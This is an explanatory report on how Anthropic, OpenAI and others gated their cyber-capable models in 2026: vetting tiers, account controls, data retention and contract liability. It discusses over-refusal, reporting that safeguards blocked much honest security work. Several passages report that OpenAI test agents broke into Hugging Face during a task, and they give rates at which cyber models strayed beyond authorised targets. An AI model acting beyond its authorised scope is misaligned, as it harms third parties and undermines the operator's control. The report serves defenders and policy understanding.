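# Limited research previews of AI security tools: data handling, audit logs and success criteria

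## What a limited preview of an AI security tool is

A limited research preview is an early release of a tool to selected users, under terms that differ from those of the finished product. In 2026 the leading AI companies used such previews for their strongest tools for finding and exploiting flaws in software. By late February 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had announced Claude Code Security, which uses an AI model to search a firm's own code for flaws. A firm had to hold an Enterprise or Team subscription and then apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026). People who maintain open-source software could also apply, free of charge and with faster handling.

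Approval can change quite little. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) is an email from Anthropic that reached the company Fintable on 2 September. It concerns a different scheme, which relaxes the restrictions on Claude models for security work. After reviewing Fintable's application, Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards on its account and would no longer block "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" by default. Pentesting, short for penetration testing, is an authorised attempt to break into a system. A red team plays the attacker in a longer exercise, and a bug bounty is a reward that a software owner pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The approval covered only that account, so a team with several would have to apply for each.

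### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Security work is dual-use when it serves both defenders and attackers. For example, a defender may write an exploit to check that a patch works, and an intruder could run the same code. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a developer who wants to patch them or from someone looking for a way to break in. The model receives only the request and the code, and neither proves who owns the code. An application procedure lets the provider assess the person making the request instead of the request itself.

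Cyber safeguards are the trained refusals and automatic filters, called classifiers, that stop a model from helping with risky security requests. A trained refusal is part of the model itself, which its developer has trained to turn down requests such as one to steal passwords. A classifier is a separate system that reads requests or outputs and flags or blocks those that look harmful. The vendor can switch off a classifier for one approved account and leave it on for everyone else, but a trained refusal applies to every account that uses the model.

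Both kinds of safeguard also block honest users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

Zero data retention (ZDR) means that the vendor does not keep prompts and outputs after it has processed a request. Firms with valuable source code like this, but it leaves the vendor with no prompts or outputs to review if it later suspects an account. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic grants ZDR automatically with access to its security programme. OpenAI's help page, as of the end of November 2026, treats ZDR and programme access as separate matters. Anthropic requires participants to accept retention unless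 they hold an exemption, according to *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its help page for the scheme.

An audit log is a time-stamped record of who did what in a system, kept for later review. It doesn't have to include the data itself. An entry might show that an employee started a scan of a particular codebase at 14:05 without including any of the code. A firm under zero data retention (ZDR) can therefore still have a detailed audit log.

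### Four kinds of release

Vendors have put four different things behind an application form, and what an outsider goes without differs each time.

Claude Code Security was a finished scanner with a dashboard, built into the web version of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Most older scanners use rule-based static analysis, which matches code against known bad patterns. They catch problems such as exposed passwords but tend to miss errors in the logic that controls who may see which records. Anthropic's tool uses a model to read the code, work out how its parts interact and trace how data moves through them. The model then tries to disprove each finding and gives the remaining findings severity and confidence ratings. A developer must approve every patch before it takes effect.

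Restricting access to a product like this does little to keep the underlying skill from attackers. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that February, and Fortune (2026) reported that the model found serious flaws, some of them decades old, without special tooling or prompting. By June Anthropic had also released a scanning product, Claude Security, which, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), runs on its public models.

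Daybreak Blue, by contrast, is a general-purpose model with some of its restraints removed. Daybreak is OpenAI's security programme, and Blue is its tier for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the system-level guardrails, which are filters outside the model that screen requests, from the general model GPT‑5.6 Sol. The model kept its trained refusals. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is similar. Google's counterpart, the Fairwind Program, offers vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

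Customers with Blue access do not automatically get reduced refusals on later models. At the end of November, Blue still reduced refusals on GPT‑5.6 Sol but not on the newer GPT‑6.2 Astra, where customers needed OpenAI's higher tier, Daybreak Red, to get them.

Red also gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, because removing filters was not enough for some customers. OpenAI tested how many requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login, each model would complete. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, an earlier specialised model, completed 57.3%, and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%. Nearly all of Sol's refusals on these requests therefore came from its training rather than its filters. One published example asks for a tool that gets past the password store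 on Apple computers and decrypts a browser's cookies, and only GPT‑5.6‑Cyber supplied one. OpenAI wrote the test itself and filled it with hard cases, so the 2.0% doesn't indicate how Blue performs on the defensive tasks it is meant for.

A model that refuses fewer requests is not always more capable. In another of OpenAI's tests, which scores both the flaws a model finds and the report it writes about them, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber scored lower than GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes this is because GPT‑5.6‑Cyber's reports were shorter and less detailed. OpenAI says GPT‑5.6‑Cyber's successor, GPT‑6 Cyber, beats the general model GPT‑6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps.

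OpenAI also trained GPT‑6 Cyber to keep to the targets a researcher has authorised. It did so because, in July, agents in its test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. To check the training, OpenAI gave the model a difficult assignment in an environment where the supporting services were off limits but easy to break into. Without safety instructions, GPT‑6 Cyber strayed from its authorised targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no straying.

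Claude Mythos Preview belongs to the fourth kind, a model that its developer withholds from general release. It was a general-purpose model, not one built for security, but its programming skill carried over into breaking software. Anthropic judged that only the most skilled humans could still match it at this. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) said that the company did not plan to make the model generally available, but hoped to release others of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Until then, the main control was choosing who could use the model.

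### Who was in Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing was the arrangement through which Anthropic made that choice. Its stated purpose was to let the defenders of widely used software find and fix flaws before models of similar ability reached people who would attack with them. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with eleven named partners:

- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA
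- the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, which brought the total to roughly 50. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to cover the research preview, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

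On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many were in sectors the first group had barely covered, including power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

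The model did not stay wholly withheld for long. Tech Jacks Solutions says the partners moved on 9 June from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5 but without the standard safeguards. From then on, Glasswing members, like Daybreak Blue customers, had a public model with fewer restraints, though it was far stronger than any the public had seen in April.

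### From February to November 2026

The programmes followed a steep rise in what the models could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, contests in which the player breaks into systems built for the purpose, rose from 27% for GPT‑5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max that November. OpenAI began in February with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which relied on automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that in April the company set out to expand the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

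| Date in 2026 | What opened | To whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot | Verified users; the more permissive models by invitation | OpenAI |
| 20 February | Claude Code Security | Enterprise and Team customers, open-source maintainers | Anthropic |
| 7 April | Project Glasswing, with Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 14 April | GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, OpenAI's first cyber-trained model | Vetted members of Trusted Access for Cyber | PYMNTS |
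| 2 June | Project Glasswing, second group | About 150 more organisations | Anthropic |
| 10 August | Daybreak Blue and Red, with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | Approved individuals and organisations | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Cyber Verification Program in three tiers | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all | Anthropic |
| 5 November | GPT‑6 Cyber | A select group of Daybreak Red customers | Riley |

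OpenAI introduced the Daybreak name in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described the initiative as more open than Anthropic's, though still gated. By autumn both companies had moved from one-off previews to trusted access programmes, which give verified users ongoing access to cyber capabilities withheld from the general public. Anthropic's October programme covers current and future models, and the members of Glasswing joined it at the highest tier.

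Anthropic widened access considerably. In April it had picked about 50 organisations for Mythos Preview. By early December an individual bug bounty hunter with a paid subscription could apply for the lowest tier and, once approved, use a later Mythos model.

OpenAI's programme grew too, but very few participants got its strongest model, GPT‑6 Cyber. That model needs separate approval on top of Daybreak Red, which individuals ordinarily cannot apply for. OpenAI rates it Critical, the top level on its own scale of cyber risk. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model with this rating can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. By then, OpenAI was opening GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, rated one level lower, to every Red customer. A participant can therefore tell little from its place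 in one of these schemes about which model it will get next.

### What each side risks

Most of the rules in these programmes go back to a risk that the vendor and the participant take on each other.

The vendor fears misuse because it has given an outsider a model that will write working exploits, and it cannot tell from a request alone whether the outsider has the right to attack the target system. OpenAI's rules limit Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, but this depends on the user's promise, which the model cannot reliably check.

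Harm can also occur when the participant is honest. Someone may steal its login to one of these programmes. Justin Beals, the head of the security startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE in June that "the organizations cleared to use them become high-value targets". The model may also go beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI lists both misuse and misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, among the risks of running models with reduced safeguards.

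A participant takes a risk by sharing its code with the vendor. The vendor returns a list of places where an attacker could get in, sometimes with a demonstration. Until the participant fixes those flaws, a thief could use the list to break in. In April, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes for many of the unpatched flaws on its own lists. These short fingerprints let it prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

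Lists of flaws can stay dangerous for some time. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic said that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. Partners could also scan open-source code, so maintainers who had signed no agreement might also be at risk.

The two risks are hard to reduce together because, to catch misuse, the vendor needs to examine prompts and outputs that contain the participant's code and its unfixed flaws. Anthropic says it requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse. Like OpenAI, it keeps some safeguards on after approval. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, therefore overstates what specialists get when it describes them as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for Claude models without their filters.

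Both companies have begun to look for a way around the conflict. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud accounts they control, an option it calls Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI requires ZDR customers who want to use GPT‑6 Cyber to set up Private Safety Processing, which automatically monitors activity across requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content.

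## How applicants are vetted and accounts secured

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access when it launched in April 2026. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described asking Claude that month about new settings in git, a tool that tracks changes to code. The request triggered Anthropic's cyber safeguards, and the error message linked to an application form. Helton applied, was approved a few days later and concluded that the verification "wasn't exactly robust". The form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention (ZDR).

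Helton compared the programme with the "know your customer" rules for banks. A bank confirms who a customer is before opening an account, works out what activity is normal for that customer, and examines risky customers more closely. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved towards this model and now ask more of applicants who want to do riskier work.

People who can't prompt the model directly need less vetting. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards an attack. Someone who receives only findings and suggested patches has much less opportunity to do this. From 21 August, therefore, Claude Enterprise customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security once an administrator had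 switched it on. Security teams that wanted to give Mythos 5 their own instructions still had to be admitted to one of the restricted programmes.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The table gives the rules from Anthropic's help page as of early December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
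|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Proof of a track record in offensive security | Proof of authority to test such systems, and details of the work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
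| Approved users | No default limit (an individual's access covers only that person) | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand was causing delays | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its top tier, "in depth in collaboration with the US government". On its help page, Anthropic doesn't name an agency or explain whether the government can veto an applicant. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify. Anthropic expects most power companies, for example, to use Defense Access, and reserves Specialized Access for teams that test such systems by attacking them with permission.

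According to the October version of Anthropic's help page, members of Project Glasswing moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models.

In October, Anthropic also listed reasons it might turn an organisation away that better paperwork wouldn't fix. The organisation's main business might have little to do with defence, or Anthropic might be unable to confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities to another use, and whether the laws that apply to the organisation could force it to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

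### One application, from form to working access

If a company wants Red Team Access for its in-house testers, one of its administrators has to apply through Anthropic's Verification Portal. The company's Claude subscription and its account on Claude Console, Anthropic's developer platform, count as separate organisations, so the administrator has to apply from the account the testers will use. Nobody can edit or cancel an application after sending it.

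The administrator gives the company's legal name, address and registration number, and shows a physical government photo ID. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. The company then supplies evidence about its red team:

- proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an audited standard for managing information security) or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year
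- the name of the team, its leader and its approximate size
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- a sign of skill, such as recognised certificates, published research or an internal test report with the sensitive parts removed

A firm that tests other companies' systems can apply with less evidence. A recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, is enough, although it doesn't guarantee approval. The credit shows that the firm has found a real flaw, but little about how it supervises its testers. A smaller firm without a credit or accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. It also needs to show public information about its services and evidence of recent client work.

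Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. It usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

Finally, the company attests that it has certain security controls, including background checks on staff. If it qualifies for Defense Access, it can start using that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. In October, Anthropic aimed to respond to applications within seven business days. By early December, it had set the separate targets in the table, so a company might get Defense Access within two days but wait more than two weeks for the tier it requested. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

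After approval, the twelve testers still need to be given access. On Claude Console, an administrator has to assign the tier to a workspace (a separate area with its own members and settings) and add only people from the team named in the application. Every administrator of the organisation also takes up a seat, so if the company has five administrators, it uses 17 of its 75 seats. If it goes over the limit, every workspace loses access until the company is back within it.

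The company can then use the models on its own code, products and infrastructure. Work for clients needs a further approval for each service, which takes about a week and involves a separate legal addendum. A penetration-testing firm admitted to Red Team Access because of its client work may therefore still have to wait before it can use the models for a client.

### OpenAI's two tiers and GPT‑6 Cyber

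The table gives the rules from OpenAI's overview of Daybreak and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | GPT‑6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | As for Daybreak Red |
| Who can apply | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | Business and enterprise organisations | Daybreak Red organisations |
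| How an organisation applies | An owner of its account applies online | An owner contacts OpenAI's account representative | Separate approval for the model |
| Extra account controls | A hardware key for individual applicants | Company-wide single sign-on | Also a list of permitted network addresses for access by API |

OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about the evidence it wants from applicants. It considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It doesn't list acceptable certificates or set a minimum record of past work, so a company's chances are harder to judge in advance than with Anthropic. It also doesn't give a target time for a decision or a standard cap on users. OpenAI approves specific people to use specific models, and a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access.

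The software company would start with Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most teams. An owner of its account submits the request, and OpenAI may ask for a longer form. *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI's form for organisations, asks whether the applicant is a government body or working on behalf of one. Persona, an identity-checking company, may then email the applicant's contact to verify the business. OpenAI also checks eligibility and suitability itself before it decides.

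If the company also wants Daybreak Red, it needs separate approval. Shao reported that OpenAI at first gave the further approval for GPT‑6 Cyber to only a few customers because of concern that the model could greatly strengthen attacks if malicious users got access to it.

After approval, Daybreak stays off until an owner turns it on for particular employees, projects, or both, depending on how the team will use it. Employees who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with their ChatGPT accounts must also turn on a switch before making a request. Changes take about 10 to 15 minutes to reach users.

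OpenAI suggests checking the set-up with a harmless request, such as a summary of a short security checklist. This confirms that the request reaches the right model, but an ordinary model with full safeguards would answer it too. In its advice on GPT‑6.1 Terra, one of its general models, OpenAI warns that an ordinary reply doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on. A company that relied on such a reply could spend its trial measuring the standard safeguards by mistake.

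Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue need a paid plan and must secure their accounts before OpenAI will verify their identity. The programme isn't available in every region.

### Account controls and the attacks they address

Careful vetting achieves little if someone else can take over the approved account, so both vendors also require account controls. Each control protects against a different kind of attack.

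**Phishing-resistant login.** Multi-factor authentication asks for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, so a thief who steals the password still needs the other factor, as Google Cloud explains. But a fake login page can ask for both the password and the code, then pass them to the real site before the code expires. Phishing-resistant login replaces the code with a cryptographic key whose response is tied to the website's address, so a response given to the fake page doesn't work on the real one. Google introduced physical keys of this kind for its accounts in 2014 to strengthen protection against sophisticated attacks, according to Google Cloud.

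Anthropic requires organisations in its two higher tiers to attest that they use phishing-resistant login. For Defense Access, any form of multi-factor authentication is enough until 15 December 2026, when the phishing-resistant login requirement will apply there too.

**Hardware keys.** A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password. Some passkeys sync between a user's devices, so an attacker who breaks into the syncing account may be able to access them. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to have at least one physical key whose passkey cannot be copied. When a user registers the physical key, it sends OpenAI signed information about its model, so OpenAI can check that it qualifies. OpenAI currently rejects two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

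OpenAI also turns off password login, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery on these accounts. This removes several ways for a thief to get in, but it makes users' mistakes harder to fix. Someone who loses a hardware key can use another registered key, or use a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours. A user who loses every sign-in method and all recovery keys may lose the account permanently, and OpenAI's support staff can't override the controls.

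**Short-lived credentials.** An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests to show it is allowed to use the model. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and developers sometimes leave keys in code by accident. If the key expires after seven days, a thief has at most a week to use it.

Anthropic wants customers to replace such keys with Workload Identity Federation, which it made generally available on 17 June (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026). A program gets a signed statement of its identity from a service that the customer already runs. Anthropic checks the statement against rules the customer has set and returns a temporary token. These tokens expire in minutes, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, so a stolen one soon stops working. An attacker who controls the program itself could still request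 new tokens.

From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys. Until then it accepts keys that expire within seven days.

In early December, Anthropic's help page still gave two different rules on API keys for the higher tiers. The instructions for applicants require organisations to attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the instructions for setting up a Console workspace require keys to be turned off altogether for Red Team Access and Specialized Access. The seven-day rule may be meant for keys elsewhere in the organisation, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. A company should plan for the stricter rule, because a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements.

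An **IP allowlist** is a list of network addresses from which the vendor accepts requests. If a thief steals an API key and uses it from an address not on the list, the request fails. The list doesn't stop a thief who has broken into the customer's network and sends requests from there. OpenAI requires an allowlist by default for access to GPT‑6 Cyber through its API.

With single sign-on, employees reach the tool through the company's central login system. If someone leaves or an attacker takes over their account, the company can cut off access by disabling one login. OpenAI requires organisations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red, and Anthropic requires it for Specialized Access.

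For its two higher tiers, Anthropic also wants testers to work on devices the organisation controls and to restrict outgoing network connections. The network restrictions can stop malware on a tester's machine from sending data out, and can keep an AI agent from reaching systems outside its assignment.

**Separate workspaces.** A company may use one vendor account for both its security team and a customer chatbot. If the reduced safeguards applied to the whole account, customers could send requests to a less restricted model. Anthropic therefore doesn't let organisations assign a tier to the default workspace on Claude Console, and OpenAI bars Daybreak from default API projects.

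On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access turns on automatically for every user, and an administrator can't restrict it to security staff. A company that wants to limit it to a few people needs an Enterprise plan or a Console account.

Keeping access off by default protects against accidental use by approved users during ordinary work. With OpenAI's earlier models, an API request that didn't specify a Daybreak tier could get the highest one available to the customer. Starting with GPT‑6.1 Terra, such a request gets the standard safeguards.

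### What the vendors verify and what they take on trust

To verify identity, Anthropic checks photo IDs and business details. It can also check some of the evidence for Red Team Access against outside sources, such as a register of accredited testing firms. OpenAI has individuals verify their identity and may have Persona verify a business.

Software enforces some of the other rules, so the vendor doesn't need to trust the customer to follow them. Claude Console counts the seats in the higher tiers and keeps a workspace inactive if its settings don't comply. OpenAI can block a request to GPT‑6 Cyber from an address that isn't on the company's allowlist.

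For several important controls, Anthropic asks only for an attestation. An organisation applying for Red Team Access attests that it carries out background checks, uses devices under its own control and restricts outgoing connections. An attestation gives Anthropic grounds to remove a customer who lied, but it doesn't prove that the background checks took place.

To confirm that users have phishing-resistant login, OpenAI checks the model of an individual's hardware key when the person registers it, whereas Anthropic asks an organisation to attest that its staff use this kind of login. Anthropic's approach is easier for a large company that already has its own login system, but it leaves more room for careless or dishonest answers.

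Permission to test a system is the hardest thing to verify. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm when they apply that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but most of the tests haven't been planned by then. A redacted report from an earlier test may show that the team does real work, but it can't show that the next target's owner has agreed. In August, OpenAI said that it too relies on legal attestations, along with usage restrictions and monitoring.

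OpenAI says on its application form that its identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It relies on them alongside its other safeguards.

### The Daybreak Blue verification error

Identity checks can go wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed on its help page that it had corrected "a technical issue in our verification process" and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts. It called this "our error" and apologised. The removals imply that the process had given access to people OpenAI had not properly verified. OpenAI did not explain the fault or say how many accounts were affected.

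Affected users could reapply by following the instructions in an email, but OpenAI would judge them under its current requirements and did not promise to restore their access. At that time, other applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal, even if the system had wrongly rejected them. OpenAI's support staff could neither change a result nor explain it in more detail.

By the end of November, OpenAI had softened this rule a little. According to its updated help page, the verification system sometimes offered another attempt, but support staff still couldn't override a decision or discuss the checks behind it. Anthropic's applicants have a clearer route, since they can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence.

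In August, OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 September to adopt hardware keys, and later extended the deadline to 1 October. Users can now lose access if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key registered. To regain access, they have to fix the problem and verify their identity again, and OpenAI may still turn them down.

### Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

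Companies that use Claude through a cloud provider (Amazon, Google or Microsoft) must still apply to Anthropic and be vetted. They must also link their cloud account by running a command that proves they administer it. Access to Mythos models starts about five business days after approval. Companies that use Claude through another firm's software, such as a coding tool, can apply for the two lower tiers but not for Specialized Access.

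Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers, has the tightest restrictions on Claude. It doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic requires by default. In early December, only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention could join the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI also offers Daybreak Blue and Red through Bedrock, where customers need the same OpenAI approval as everyone else.

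Anthropic itself decides on applications to use Claude with reduced safeguards on Google Cloud, so acceptance into Google's own Fairwind Program does not give a company that access.

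## What participants agree to: permitted use, liability and secrecy

Once a vendor admits a company to a preview, a contract sets most of the limits on what the company may do. The vendor usually can't tell who owns the code in a request, so it relies on the company's promises and on its right to cut off access or claim money if the company breaks them.

### Which code and systems a company may test

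Anthropic's sign-up form for Claude Code Security required a company to scan only code that it owned and had all the necessary rights to scan, and to have someone from its security team approve its use of the preview. The form excluded code "owned by or licensed from third parties", except for open-source projects that the company maintained or actively contributed to.

Most products include code that their maker doesn't own. A company that sells accounting software, for example, might combine its own code with a payment library from a supplier and an open-source library for reading spreadsheets. Under these terms, it couldn't scan the payment library, and it could scan the spreadsheet library only if it actively contributed to that project. The form didn't define active contribution, so it is unclear whether one small fix would be enough. A trial could leave serious flaws in the product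 unexamined, because an attacker can use a flaw in a library as easily as one in the company's own code.

According to Anthropic, all three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program allow independent bug bounty research. Participants can therefore test the systems of other companies that have invited outsiders to do so, as well as their own organisation's systems.

Activities prohibited in every tier include denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops responding), mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion and election interference. There is no exception for authorised tests, so a company can't use Claude to flood its own website with traffic to see whether it would survive.

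### OpenAI's Trusted Access addendum

In August 2026, organisations that applied for Trusted Access for Cyber had to accept a participant addendum that modified their general services agreement with OpenAI. The person who signed also had to confirm that they had the authority to bind the organisation and had obtained all necessary internal approvals.

OpenAI allowed access only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and only by the customer's own staff. The customer had to keep the information in its application up to date. For example, a company that applied to review code and later wanted to develop exploits would have to tell OpenAI in writing. If it didn't, OpenAI could treat that as a material breach, one serious enough to justify ending the contract.

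The addendum defined cyber abuse mainly as a list of techniques, including exploitation, credential theft, malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on the same network). Because red teams use many of these with permission, OpenAI exempted defensive work, research and authorised testing, provided that the activity didn't enable real-world harm, target live systems without permission or give "actionable assistance for abuse".

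By the end of November, OpenAI's Daybreak help page defined cyber abuse more briefly, as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. This includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper permission or "in excess of granted authorization". The new definition puts less weight on technique and more on permission. For example, a tester hired to attack a company's website commits abuse by going on to attack its payroll system, even without meaning any harm.

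OpenAI has also renamed the application form since August. A company applying now should rely on the terms attached to its own application, not the August text.

**Credentials.** The addendum made the customer responsible for everything anyone did with its approved credentials (its organisation ID, API keys and user IDs). The customer could give access only to staff who needed it and could not share the credentials with outsiders. It needed OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the capabilities they gave access to.

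A customer had to notify OpenAI immediately if it knew of or reasonably suspected unauthorised use, including use by its own employees outside the approved purposes. For example, a company that caught one of its testers probing a stranger's website would have to report it.

OpenAI could take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business. It could end access without a refund, ask for more documents or impose new conditions, and it didn't have to show that the customer had broken a rule.

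On its help page, Anthropic reserves the right to reduce or withdraw an organisation's access to the Cyber Verification Program if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement its main business contract, give it a broader power to suspend, change or discontinue a whole programme, and it owes notice only if the programme's own terms provide for it. By contrast, an ordinary business customer gets 30 days' notice when Anthropic ends the contract without a specific reason. A security team that relies on one of these models for incident response needs a fallback, because it could lose access during an incident.

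Government users faced stricter limits. OpenAI let them use their version of Trusted Access only for defensive work on an approved government mission, a government environment or infrastructure that a government had designated for protection, and barred offensive operations. A defence contractor with this access could use it to support the approved government work, but not to protect its own corporate network.

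In its current onboarding guide, OpenAI also advises customers to begin with a narrow task whose results someone can review, and to keep people involved in decisions about serious findings and how to fix them.

### Who bears which loss

If something goes wrong, a liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. An indemnity commits one party to cover the other's losses when an outsider makes a claim.

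Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company's main contract for business customers, are fairly balanced on the cap. Neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and neither owes anything for indirect losses such as lost profits. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, and each side gives one:

- Anthropic covers claims that a customer's paid, permitted use of its services, or the resulting output, violates someone's intellectual property.
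- The customer covers claims about the data it submitted, and claims about use that violates Anthropic's rules.

The balance shifts for previews. Anthropic provides beta services, a category that includes previews, "as-is" and with no obligation to indemnify the customer. It limits its own liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the previous twelve months, whichever is less. An open-source maintainer who has paid Anthropic nothing could therefore recover nothing. The customer's indemnity to Anthropic remains, and it still has no cap. (Another clause lets Anthropic keep data from certain models even if it has promised a customer zero data retention.)

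OpenAI's terms for previews are similar. Its *Service terms*, as updated on 13 November 2026, offer beta services "as is" and exclude them from the company's indemnities. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary of the company's general contract, a customer can recover no more than it paid in the past twelve months. The summary also quotes a clause under which OpenAI has no liability for beta services.

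This clause may not cover Trusted Access. OpenAI defines beta services to include alpha, preview and early-access releases, but the August application form called Trusted Access a pilot. Customers may want to ask whether the clause applies.

The August addendum placed much heavier obligations on the customer. The customer had to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from any use of the customer's approved credentials that violated the addendum. The usual limits on the customer's liability didn't apply to anything under the addendum. OpenAI exempted government bodies from the indemnity if the law barred them from agreeing to one.

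Suppose a company has paid a vendor $200,000 over the past year. The vendor's tool suggests a faulty patch, a developer approves it, and the company's online shop goes down for a day. Repairs cost $50,000 and the company loses $500,000 in sales.

If the tool is an Anthropic preview, the company can recover at most $1,000 and bears at least $549,000 itself. If the tool is a finished Anthropic product, the cap rises to $200,000, but lost sales don't count, so the company could claim only the $50,000 for repairs. It would still have to show that Anthropic was legally responsible. The preview cap thus reduces what this company can recover by at most $49,000, although the two caps differ by $199,000. Under OpenAI's ordinary cap, the company would bear at least $350,000, and it would bear the whole loss if the tool counted as a beta service.

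The company could lose far more through a stolen API key. Suppose a thief uses a key with Trusted Access to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital wins $3 million from OpenAI. Under the August addendum, the company would owe OpenAI the full $3 million, 15 times its annual fees. The indemnity has no exception for theft, even if the customer reports it at once.

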